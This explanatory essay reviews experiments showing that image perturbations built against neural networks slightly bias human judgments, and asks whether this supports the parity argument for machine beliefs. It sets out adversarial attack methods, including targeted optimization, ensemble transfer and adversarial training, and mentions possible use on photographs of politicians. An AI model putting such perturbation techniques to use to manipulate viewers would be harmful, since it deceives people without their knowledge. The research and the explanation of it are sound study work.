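# Adversarial examples that fool humans, and whether they weaken the case against machine beliefs

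## What is the parity argument?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system give a wrong answer. The best-known ones target neural networks, which are programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting many internal numbers until their answers fit a large collection of examples. Some of the resulting errors are so strange that they raise the question of whether a system that fails this way has any beliefs at all. The parity argument is a reply to the view that it has none. According to the argument, people have beliefs, and a good enough adversarial example would make them fail in the same strange way, so this kind of failure cannot prove that a system has no beliefs.

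In the standard example of a machine being fooled, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier (a network that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list) labelled the result a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reproduce the example in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* and point out that the pattern changed each pixel by less than one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which is too little to survive in an ordinary image file. People can find no meaningful structure in the pattern even when it is magnified enough to see.

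The human case comes from the same paper. Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a spider with a much stronger pattern, also computed with neural networks, and flashed the result at volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers often reported a snake.

On the natural reading, those volunteers were mistaken. They were also manipulable, since the experimenters had built the pattern to push answers toward "snake". But their behavior is easy to explain. They thought they saw a snake and wanted to answer correctly, so they pressed the button for "snake". Behavior is intentionally unintelligible when no reasonable attribution of beliefs and desires explains or predicts it, and a person can be mistaken and manipulable while still behaving in ways that their beliefs and desires clearly explain.

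### How an attack works

The pattern that Goodfellow and his co-authors added to the panda image is a perturbation, a change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example. Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that attackers also make nonsense patterns that networks label as familiar objects. These adversarial examples don't start from an ordinary input.

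An adversarial example does not have to be imperceptible, although many people assume it does. Elsayed and colleagues reject that assumption because it would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition: changing how a person classifies a picture means changing what the person perceives. They also refuse to define adversarial examples as inputs on which a machine and a person disagree, since a person could then never fall for one. Their test is whether the answer is wrong. In their example, a system has to tell whether numbers are prime, and the right answer is the mathematical one, whatever a hurried human would guess. "Wrong" is harder to define for photographs, so as a working rule they count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the picture before anyone altered it.

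An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would then be correct. So researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. They usually measure the change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the change across the whole image. If an attacker alters one pixel value by 3, another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is 5.

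With a budget in place, the attack is an optimization problem that fits on one line:

minimize −log P(t | X′) subject to ‖X′ − X‖∞ ≤ ε

X is the original image and X′ is the perturbed one, which the attacker chooses within the budget. The target t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and P(t | X′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to that label when given X′. The negative logarithm falls as this probability rises, so minimizing it maximizes the probability. It is about 4.6 when the probability is 1 percent, about 0.7 at 50 percent, and zero at 100 percent. The condition on the right keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Elsayed and colleagues instead required the largest change to equal ε exactly, and for pictures like the spider they set ε to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Volunteers could see a perturbation of that size on the screen, but it was generally too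 small to change what a person with unlimited time would call the picture.

This is a targeted attack, meaning one designed to produce a particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer.

To solve the problem efficiently, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the system's internal parameters, which nobody has for a brain. With that access, the attacker can calculate, for every pixel at once, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of the target. The attacker then nudges each pixel in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats.

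Attackers can get around the obstacle with a less powerful method that relies on transfer. An attack built on one system often works on another that the attacker could not inspect. Elsayed and colleagues review earlier work in which attacks transferred between networks with different architectures or training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, a quite different kind of program. Transfer improves when the attacker optimizes against several networks together, because an image that fools five of them is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues built their images against ten networks and then tested them on people.

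### Beliefs as a way of predicting behavior

The idea that behavior may or may not be intelligible in terms of beliefs and desires owes much to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a system does, which he called stances. Datteri (2023) summarizes them in a paper on how people explain the behavior of artificial agents.

A robotic vacuum cleaner leaves the living room half finished and drives to the kitchen. From the physical stance, we explain this by the machine's physical state: the battery voltage has dropped, a circuit has switched, and current flows to the wheels. From the design stance, we ignore the electronics and consider what the makers built the machine to do, which is to return to its charging dock when the battery runs low. The dock is in the kitchen, so the machine will go there. From the intentional stance, we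 treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It wants to recharge, believes that the dock is in the kitchen, and acts accordingly. People talk this way without any philosophy. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) opens with an onlooker who exclaims that the vacuum cleaner "wants to go to the kitchen".

The intentional stance explains some errors well. If the owner moves the dock from the kitchen to the hall while the machine is off, the machine will still drive to the kitchen. We can predict this by attributing to it a false belief about where the dock is. But suppose the machine spins on the spot whenever a lamp flickers at a certain rate. No belief about the apartment makes spinning a sensible way to get a clean floor or a full battery. We could attribute to the machine a desire to spin under flickering lamps, but that would only redescribe the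 behavior, which is why the definition of intentional unintelligibility includes the word "reasonable". We may still be able to explain behavior that is unintelligible in this sense from the design stance. For example, an engineer might find that the flicker disrupts a light sensor.

Someone can take the intentional stance towards a system without holding that it really has beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of a person who says that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. The remark is useful shorthand, and people who make it don't treat the watch as something that can understand them.

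Interpretationism is the view that a system really has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and quotes Dennett as saying that any system whose behavior can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires to it "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that this view defines beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings do not directly matter. They contrast this with representationalism, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role.

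For an interpretationist, behavior that resists interpretation counts directly against having beliefs, while a representationalist can treat it as a clue, perhaps a weak one, to what is inside the system. But interpretationists do not require perfect prediction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 formulation, which requires only that the attribution of beliefs predict the system's actions "sufficiently well". Interpretationists can therefore disagree about how much failure is too much.

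### The objection and the reply

The objection to machine beliefs runs as follows.

(1) Under optimized attack, AI systems behave in ways that no reasonable attribution of beliefs and desires explains.

(2) Whatever behaves in such ways has no beliefs.

(3) So AI systems have no beliefs.

The parity reply accepts (1), at least for the sake of argument, and goes after (2).

(4) Optimized attacks would make people behave in such ways too.

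(5) People have beliefs.

So (2) is false.

The reply is valid, meaning that if (4) and (5) are true, then (2) must be false. Premise (2) is the claim that anything that would behave unintelligibly under optimized attack has no beliefs. Premises (4) and (5) together imply that at least one person would behave that way and does have beliefs. One such person is enough to refute (2), so the reply doesn't require everyone to be vulnerable.

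The first formula has "would behave", while (2) has "behaves". If (2) covered only systems that somebody has actually attacked, a person whom nobody has attacked could not be a counterexample. But the objection would then be odd, because a network could have beliefs until someone first attacked it. Both sides do better to read (2) as a claim about dispositions, about what a system would do if someone attacked it. "Such ways" also has to mean the same thing throughout. If (1) and (2) concern behavior that defies interpretation, but (4) is true only of ordinary mistakes, then the reply uses the phrase in two senses and does not refute the objection.

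Even if the parity reply succeeds, it does not show that any machine has beliefs. Birds hear without outer ears, so lacking outer ears does not make an animal deaf. Anyone who concluded that earthworms are deaf because they have no outer ears therefore needs a new argument, but the example of birds does not show that earthworms can hear. Similarly, the parity reply removes one argument for (3) without settling whether (3) is true.

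Some arguments against machine beliefs do not rely on adversarial examples. Shanahan denies that a simple question-answering system built on a language model (a network trained to predict how a text continues) has beliefs in the proper sense. He argues that such a system cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, since it does not share the world in which people check what they say. Evidence that altered images also fool humans does not affect this argument.

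The opposite conclusion needs positive evidence, and Smolin and Wilder show what it might look like. They asked language models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the number ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This supports the claim that the notion of belief is useful for predicting how these models answer ordinary questions, though the questions were not optimized attacks.

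### Versions in print

The numbered premises are a reconstruction, since no known publication states the objection or the reply in exactly this form. The closest match is in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where the philosophers Cappelen and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They describe "the simple argument from failure," in which a language model seems to understand, reason or plan, but a wider look at its behavior reveals failures that dispel the impression. One of their examples is the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. When they changed the puzzle so that the boat could hold everything at once, ChatGPT still produced the familiar series of separate crossings.

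Cappelen and Dever answer with a parity claim, under the heading "All of This, and More is True of Humans!" People also fail catastrophically in the wrong circumstances, yet they have minds, so the skeptic's argument proves too much. This reply has the same structure as (4), (5) and the denial of (2), but it concerns different failures. Cappelen and Dever discuss invented facts, bad plans and reasoning that breaks when the wording changes, none of which requires an adversary who searches for the worst possible input.

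Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a slight change in how someone phrases a question can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of animals or humans. If so, people and machines may not be on a par.

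*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) argues that many strict definitions of belief would also rule out beliefs that people really hold. Smolin and Wilder make a similar argument about incoherence. Language models give contradictory answers when someone reframes a question, and their stated probabilities break the rules of probability, but humans do both too.

The parity reply has to overcome a contrast between humans and networks in the literature on images. Zhou and Firestone begin from the usual view that adversarial examples fool networks "unlike humans", and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes the first impression that such images could never confuse a person. Someone who keeps that impression will reject (4) at once.

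Premises (1) and (4) are largely empirical, since testing them means attacking people and machines and seeing what they do. But somebody also has to judge when no reasonable interpretation fits the behavior, and no experiment can settle that. Premise (2) is entirely philosophical, because it concerns what having a belief requires. One could try to base it on conditions like those in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, on which beliefs should be accurate, fit together, appear across different domains and guide behavior, but one would then have to argue that failure under attack is enough to violate them. Both sides accept premise (5), that people have beliefs. A few philosophers deny it, but they have no reason to raise an objection that singles out machines.

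## Do perturbations built against networks shift human judgments?

Premise (4) of the parity reply, that optimized attacks would make people behave unintelligibly, can be true only if such attacks affect people. As of 2018, nobody had thoroughly tested the common view that small perturbations built against networks have no effect on human vision. Most of the direct evidence now comes from two papers by overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Google. Both found that the perturbations shift people's judgments in the direction of the attack, and the later one measured how much weaker the effect is in people than in a network.

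### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

To make transfer to people as likely as possible, Elsayed and colleagues attacked their ten networks jointly, by combining the probabilities that the ten gave to the target label t:

P_joint(t | X′) ∝ [P₁(t | X′) × P₂(t | X′) × … × P₁₀(t | X′)]^(1/10)

The right-hand side is a geometric mean, and the sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to one. A geometric mean drops sharply if any of its values is close to zero. If nine networks give the target a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is only about 0.36. The attacker therefore gains most by changing the output of the network that still gives the target a low probability. For the main test, the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

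They also put a blurring layer in front of each network. The human eye resolves fine detail only near the center of gaze, so a fine pattern in the corner of a picture could fool a network but be invisible to a person. The layer blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the center, using measurements from the visual system of macaque monkeys and the known distance between the viewer and the screen. The attack therefore had to use detail that a person could see.

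Thirty-eight people then took part in the experiment, sitting 61 centimeters from a fast screen. In each session they sorted pictures into one of two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen, then the picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the processing of the picture. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. The task was a forced choice, meaning they had to pick one of the answers offered.

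The short exposure makes small effects measurable. People with plenty of time almost never misidentify a photograph of a cat, so a slight bias toward "dog" doesn't show up in their answers. At 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and a slight bias changes the error rate. A short exposure also leaves less time for feedback from later to earlier stages of visual processing, which may be one of the brain's defenses against these perturbations.

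Each session mixed clean photographs, which gave the ordinary error rate, with photographs perturbed toward the opposite category at ε = 32. If people make more errors on the perturbed photographs, the perturbation may only have degraded the image. To check for this, the researchers also included photographs to which they added the perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics as the original, but it no longer lines up with the picture, so a stroke that weakened the outline of an ear might now fall on the carpet.

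On two networks that the researchers had not used to build the attack, the upright perturbations produced the target label 57 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the network and the category pair. The flipped perturbations changed the networks' answers on at most 1.5 percent of pictures.

Flipping does not fully rule out the possibility that perturbations only make pictures harder to recognize. When one of two buttons is right, every mistake counts as a success for the attacker, so a perturbation that merely made a cat unrecognizable would still raise the number of "dog" answers. To address this, the researchers added a condition they called "false", in which both buttons were wrong. They perturbed a picture of something else, such as an airplane, toward "dog" or "cat", with a slightly larger ε of 40. If perturbations only make pictures harder to recognize, people should pick the target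 half the time.

Participants picked the category that the perturbation targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was concentrated in quick answers and was not statistically significant among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster because the perturbation had made them more confident.

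When the right answer was available, people made more errors on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and more than on pictures with the flipped perturbation. The second comparison matters more, and the paper's supplement breaks it down by person. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, as did 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The total is 61 of 91, or two thirds, compared with the half or so expected if orientation made no difference. (Many of the 38 participants judged more than one pair, so the 91 includes repeats.) Averaged over all trials, the difference was statistically significant for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001 for both), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The borderline result is a little odd, because spiders and snakes showed the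 strongest bias when both answers were wrong, but this pair also had the fewest participants.

The best-known picture from the experiment is a spider that volunteers took for a snake, but that result rests on very few people. In the conference version of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues report that one of four viewers (25 percent) called the clean photograph a snake, compared with four of the six (67 percent) who saw the perturbed one. In the talk slides *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) add that none of 13 people called it a snake when they could look for longer. The evidence for an effect comes from the averages over many pictures.

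One conference reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people had hit the wrong button, since the buttons swapped meaning from session to session. Labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback made that less likely, and accidental presses should be as common with flipped perturbations as with upright ones. Another reviewer suspected that dogs and cats look alike at a glance. They do, but this cannot explain why turning the perturbation upside down changes the error rate, or why people call an airplane a dog more often when the perturbation targets "dog". The same reviewer objected that people normally look at things for as long as they like, and the 2018 experiment did not adequately address this objection.

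### The same pictures without a time limit

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, the first of which had already appeared in Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 paper, according to the 2023 paper's note on data availability. Both papers report 38 participants, of whom 35 judged cats and dogs, 24 judged spiders and snakes, and 32 judged broccoli and cabbage. Treating the two reports as separate evidence would count the same data twice, and the 2023 paper does not replicate the earlier result.

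It does put a size on it. People made roughly 4 to 9 more errors per hundred on the perturbed pictures than on the flipped controls. (That range is a 95 percent confidence interval.)

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt their own Experiment 1 result. An ε of 32 is larger than attacks on networks normally need, and an upright perturbation may hide the details that separate a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers something unimportant. To look into this, they had 50 people classify images of cats and dogs online with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the upright perturbations and 8.9 percent in the comparison condition.

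The researchers concede that hidden detail may therefore explain part of the original effect. If some useful detail is missing from the picture, people cannot recover it by looking longer. But a lasting bias toward the target would also produce extra errors, and a task with two buttons cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the result qualifies the claim in Elsayed and colleagues' slides that the effect mostly vanishes with longer viewing. The slides illustrate that claim with only the spider picture, while 50 people looking at many pictures still made 4.6 more errors per hundred.

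Short exposure gives the perturbation a chance to matter by weakening the main content of the picture. In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues instead removed the main content from the decision. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same vase or omelet, so the subject of the photograph gave no reason to choose either. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

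This allowed much smaller perturbations, with ε set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. The researchers built them against six networks. Because online participants view their screens from different distances and angles, the perturbations had to keep working after the picture was randomly rotated, shrunk and shifted. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, who each answered 104 questions. Eight of these were checks with obvious answers, such as whether an unaltered dog or an unaltered cat looks more like a cat, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed too many of them.

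People compared a different pair of versions in each of the three experiments. The examples in this table use cats, but the researchers also tested several other categories.

| Experiment | The two versions | Question | Bias, in points above 50% | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat pushed toward "cat", and the same cat pushed away from "cat" | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 | One version may simply be sharper |
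| 3 | Another object pushed toward "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| 4 | An omelet pushed toward "cat", and the same omelet pushed toward "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks of trials: which looks more like a truck? | 5 to 7 | The question hardly makes sense |

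The biases are given as 95 percent confidence intervals over all four perturbation sizes. Every category tested gave a result above chance in each experiment, and the bias grew with ε.

The question in Experiment 2 is natural, because people can sensibly say which of two cat pictures is more cat-like. But pushing a picture toward "cat" may sharpen it and pushing it away may blur it, in which case people are only choosing the clearer photograph. Experiment 3 addresses this by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, which has identical statistics. However, the two may not be equally visible when added to a photograph. In a further test, people found the unmirrored versions more distorted, although the researchers report that this distortion does not explain the choices.

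Experiment 4 controls for both sharpness and distortion. Suppose a participant always picks the more distorted of two omelet pictures, and that this picture happens to be the one pushed toward "cat". Her choice counts as following the perturbation when the question is about cats and as going against it when the question is about trucks, so she scores exactly 50 percent over both questions. The same is true of someone who always picks the sharper picture, the brighter one, or the one on the left. People can score above 50 percent only if their choices depend on the question.

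The remaining concern is that asking which omelet looks more like a cat is strange. People may interpret the question differently, but this confusion should make their answers more random and pull the score toward 50 percent, so it could more easily hide a real effect than create one. For this reason, Experiment 4 is the best single piece of evidence in the two papers, and Experiment 2 shows that the effect does not depend on an odd question.

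Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result, or that more conspicuous perturbations worked better than less conspicuous ones. When they shuffled the data at random, the effects disappeared.

### How large is the effect?

In Experiment 4, people's choices matched the smallest perturbations (ε = 2) on 52 percent of trials. Veerabadran and colleagues ran the same two-way comparison on a network they had not used to build the attack, and its choices matched the perturbations on 85.3 percent. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the attack used no inside information about either the people or that network.

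Guessing would give 50 percent, so people were 2 points above chance and the network was about 35 points above, nearly 18 times as far. In a simple model where the perturbation decides some answers outright and a coin toss decides the rest, the perturbation would decide 4 in every 100 human answers and about 71 in every 100 network answers.

The researchers mention inattention as a minor factor in why people seemed less sensitive than the network, because anyone who ignores the pictures will score 50 percent. For inattention to explain the whole difference, people would have to ignore the pictures on about 94 percent of trials, and participants that careless would not have got past the questions with obvious answers.

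An effect this small can still be reliable if there are enough answers. If the 96 real questions per person were evenly split among the four sizes of perturbation, each of the 389 participants answered 24 questions at ε = 2, for a total of about 9,300 answers. In that many coin tosses, the share of heads is typically within about half a percentage point of 50 percent, so a result of 52 percent is hard to explain by chance. With only 24 answers, chance would typically move one participant's score by about 10 points, so nobody could detect a 2-point bias in their own answers.

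The strength of a network's bias on a given pair of pictures also only weakly predicts the strength of the human bias. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two for each pair, using a network that had played no part in the attack. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the order and 0 is none. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in rank (0.29 squared).

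### A bias without a false answer

A network fooled by the attack classifies the omelet as a cat. Participants in Experiment 4 only had to say which of two omelets looked more like a cat, and neither answer is false. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single perturbed pictures and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16.

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically reported choosing arbitrarily between two nearly identical pictures. Elsayed and Mozer compare this to other experiments in which people use signals too faint to notice or feel confident about. They also say that people still see the original object clearly when machines no longer identify it.

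Experiments 2 to 4 show that people are sensitive to the perturbations and that an attacker can use this to bias people's choices, but strictly speaking they do not show that adversarial examples fool people. Only Experiment 1 produced extra wrong answers, both with short exposures and in its unlimited-time variant, and hidden detail may account for some of them.

The choices in Experiment 4 are as easy to explain by beliefs and desires as mistaking the spider for a snake. The participant believes she is looking at two pictures of an omelet, wants to do what the researchers asked, has no strong reason to prefer either picture, and goes with a faint impression. The experiments support the claim that perturbations built against networks can manipulate people slightly and sometimes cause mistakes, which is a much weaker claim than premise (4).

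A weak bias could still matter in practice. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that software can produce these perturbations automatically, so someone could apply them to many pictures, and that a small influence on each viewer may add up to a dependable influence on a population. They imagine a photograph of a politician altered to make the person look more trustworthy. So far they have only made things look more like cats, clocks and other visible objects, and they say nobody knows whether the method extends to trust. Another difficulty is that the bias shows up when nothing else in the pictures favors either choice, while people usually have many other reasons to trust or distrust a politician.

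### Why people respond at all

Elsayed and colleagues informally inspected their perturbed pictures by eye and noticed some recurring changes. The attack broke up the outlines of objects, strengthened other edges, altered textures, and made use of dark areas, where a small change in brightness is easier to see. The researchers also suspected that transfer to people depended on attacking many networks together and on the layer that imitates the blur of the eye. In their 2023 experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues kept the blur but could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from including it, and they concluded that it was not essential.

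They then asked whether the kind of network matters. A convolutional network detects small local patterns throughout a picture and combines them in stages into larger ones. Its inventors borrowed this arrangement from the visual system. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches, and every patch can influence the processing of every other, however far apart they are. Engineers first developed this design for language, without basing it on the visual system. The researchers built attacks with each kind, using networks that were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate.

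When the researchers repeated Experiment 4 with these attacks, people's choices matched the convolutional attacks 51.5 percent of the time and the self-attention attacks 52.5 percent. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of attack directly at ε = 16. Both versions of a picture were now perturbed toward the same target, and 396 people chose the one that looked more like that target. They preferred the self-attention version on roughly 60 to 63 percent of trials.

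Veerabadran and colleagues connect this preference to shape. Earlier work had found that people recognize objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. In their own tests, the self-attention network relied on shape somewhat more than the convolutional one (46.9 against 41.7 percent on a standard measure). Its perturbations also followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to choose the version whose perturbation contained more edges, although that correlation was weak (0.16).

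This explanation is plausible, but Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard that makes Experiment 4 convincing. Both versions aim at the same target, so the researchers could not swap the question and check whether people's choices changed. Someone who prefers the picture with more visible structure would give the same answers. The researchers ruled out differences in overall brightness and contrast, but people may have been choosing the edges themselves. It is also unclear why the two kinds of attack differed so much side by side when they differed by only one point in the version of Experiment 4.

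The finding that perturbations built against both kinds of network affect people matters more for the general explanation. Self-attention networks don't resemble the visual system as convolutional networks do, yet their perturbations affect people at least as much. That resemblance might have explained the effect if only convolutional networks produced it, so Veerabadran and colleagues look for the reason in the pictures instead. They propose that people and networks have both become sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. Simple statistics include a picture's average brightness, its contrast, and how closely neighboring pixels resemble each other. Higher-order statistics describe how many pixels vary together, as they do along the edge of a leaf or in a patch of fur. A system that learns to recognize cats from photographs will pick up such regularities, whatever it is made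 of. On this account, an attack adds a trace of the regularities that go with cats, too faint to make anything look like a cat but strong enough to influence both people and networks.

The evidence for this is indirect. Flipping or mirroring a perturbation preserves its simple statistics but weakens its effect, so those statistics cannot fully explain the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which Han and co-authors found that the early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. But none of these experiments varied a particular higher-order statistic to test whether human judgments changed with it, so the proposal rests on the failure of simpler explanations.

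The main rival explanation for the short exposures is that the perturbation hides useful detail. Cats and dogs differ in the shape of their ears and muzzles, for instance. An attack that lowers the probability of "cat" will tend to damage those parts of the picture, and a flipped perturbation will tend to miss them. A person who can't make out the ears in a 63-millisecond glimpse has to guess more often, and all the wrong guesses go to "dog". This fully fits the finding that people do worse with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, and it doesn't require any trace of a dog in the picture.

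However, hidden detail is a poor explanation of the "false" condition. An airplane has no cat or dog features to cover up, except perhaps some accidental likeness, yet people chose the animal that the attack aimed at. Hidden detail doesn't explain Experiment 4 any better, since people's choices between the same two omelets changed with the question. Large perturbations probably both hide detail and exploit a sensitivity that people share with networks, and the experiments don't show how much each effect adds to the errors. At ε = 2 a perturbation can hide very little, so the small bias that remains is better evidence of shared sensitivity.

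Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the human response is weak because people learn from richer experience than the still photographs used to train networks. Networks also learn only to label pictures, while people use vision for many purposes, and networks represent depth and separate objects at best implicitly. Other researchers have made networks harder to attack by changing each of these things. The suggestions are reasonable, but the five experiments do not test them.

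### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat either study in these two years. Experiments 2 to 4 partly confirm one another, since each had its own controls and hundreds of participants, but the same team ran all three. Some newer work is relevant to explaining the results.

Earlier researchers had produced large effects on people using robustified networks, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations affect them less. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the output of an image generator, instead of perturbing photographs, for pictures to which two such networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

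People agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85 to 87 percent of the time, while the four networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The networks' scores are partly a product of the design. The two networks being compared always disagree and the participant sides with one of them, so every answer that counts for one network counts against the other, and the average must be near 50 percent. The main finding is that no network stood out. If one of the four had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored far above 50 percent and the others would have fallen below.

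A second result from Reznik and colleagues avoids this problem. They tested 17 other robustified networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. So the networks share something with people but draw the lines between categories in different places. This fits the small biases reported in 2023, since a perturbation can push a person and a network in the same direction even if the network is much closer to changing its answer. Reznik and colleagues likewise write that transfer can come from a partial match between two systems.

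*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reviews the wider literature and similarly describes people and models as differing systematically, with or without a time limit.

One observation suggests stronger effects from small perturbations. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) discusses a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same picture, and whose responses seem closer to human perception than usual. When attacks with ε = 8 fooled this classifier, the perturbations "not infrequently" changed how the pictures looked to people as well. This was an informal impression, not the result of a controlled experiment, and the pictures came from CIFAR-100, whose images are so small that a few pixels can make up a whole ear. But ε = 8 is a standard limit on perturbation size in tests of networks, and those tests count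 every changed answer as an error, on the assumption that a perturbation of that size never changes what a person sees.

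## Has a person who is swayed by a stronger perturbation made a mistake?

Researchers can sway people's answers much more if they build the perturbations with robustified networks. But these perturbations may also change what the picture shows, in which case a person who gives a new answer may be right.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until it gives the right labels to a large set of pictures. In adversarial training, which produces a robustified network, an attacker alters each picture first. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a formula that amounts to this:

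minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its label, δ is the perturbation, θ stands for the network's parameters, and f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered picture. L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the label y a low probability. The attacker's job, shown in brackets, is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, the attacker attacks the adjusted network, and the two steps repeat. In Bartoldson and colleagues' version, the attacker takes ten steps per picture, so each round of training requires about nine times as much computation as usual.

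Perturbations built against a robustified network often look like something to people, such as a snout or a wing. The likely reason is that an ordinary network can rely on faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, which an attacker can reverse with a tiny perturbation. Adversarial training keeps reversing those patterns, so the network has to learn to use features that a small perturbation can't reverse, such as strong outlines and large patches of texture. An attack on the finished network then has to change those outlines and textures, which people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues noticed that the attacks on their best network altered edges, textures and colors in the important parts of the picture.

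The formula assumes that the label y still fits the picture after the attack, which isn't always true. In one of Bartoldson and colleagues' examples, the ten-step training attack changed a picture of a horse into one that people might call a horse, a dog or a blend of the two. Training on that picture would still push the network to answer "horse".

### Nine categories and a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed photographs with four versions of the same network, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, followed by a blank screen and nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. People had no time limit for choosing.

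The nine-button task avoids a weakness of Elsayed and colleagues' two-button task, in which every wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. With nine buttons, if a perturbation only made a dog unrecognizable, people would guess and pick the target category about 11 percent of the time.

The network trained with a budget of 3 had the largest effect on people. When the researchers used it for untargeted attacks with a budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original category. In targeted attacks with the same budget, people chose the prescribed category about 60 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the time for photographs from outside the standard collection.

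Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category also had little effect, as long as the change stayed within the budget. The supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that random noise of size 30 raised the error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 percent.

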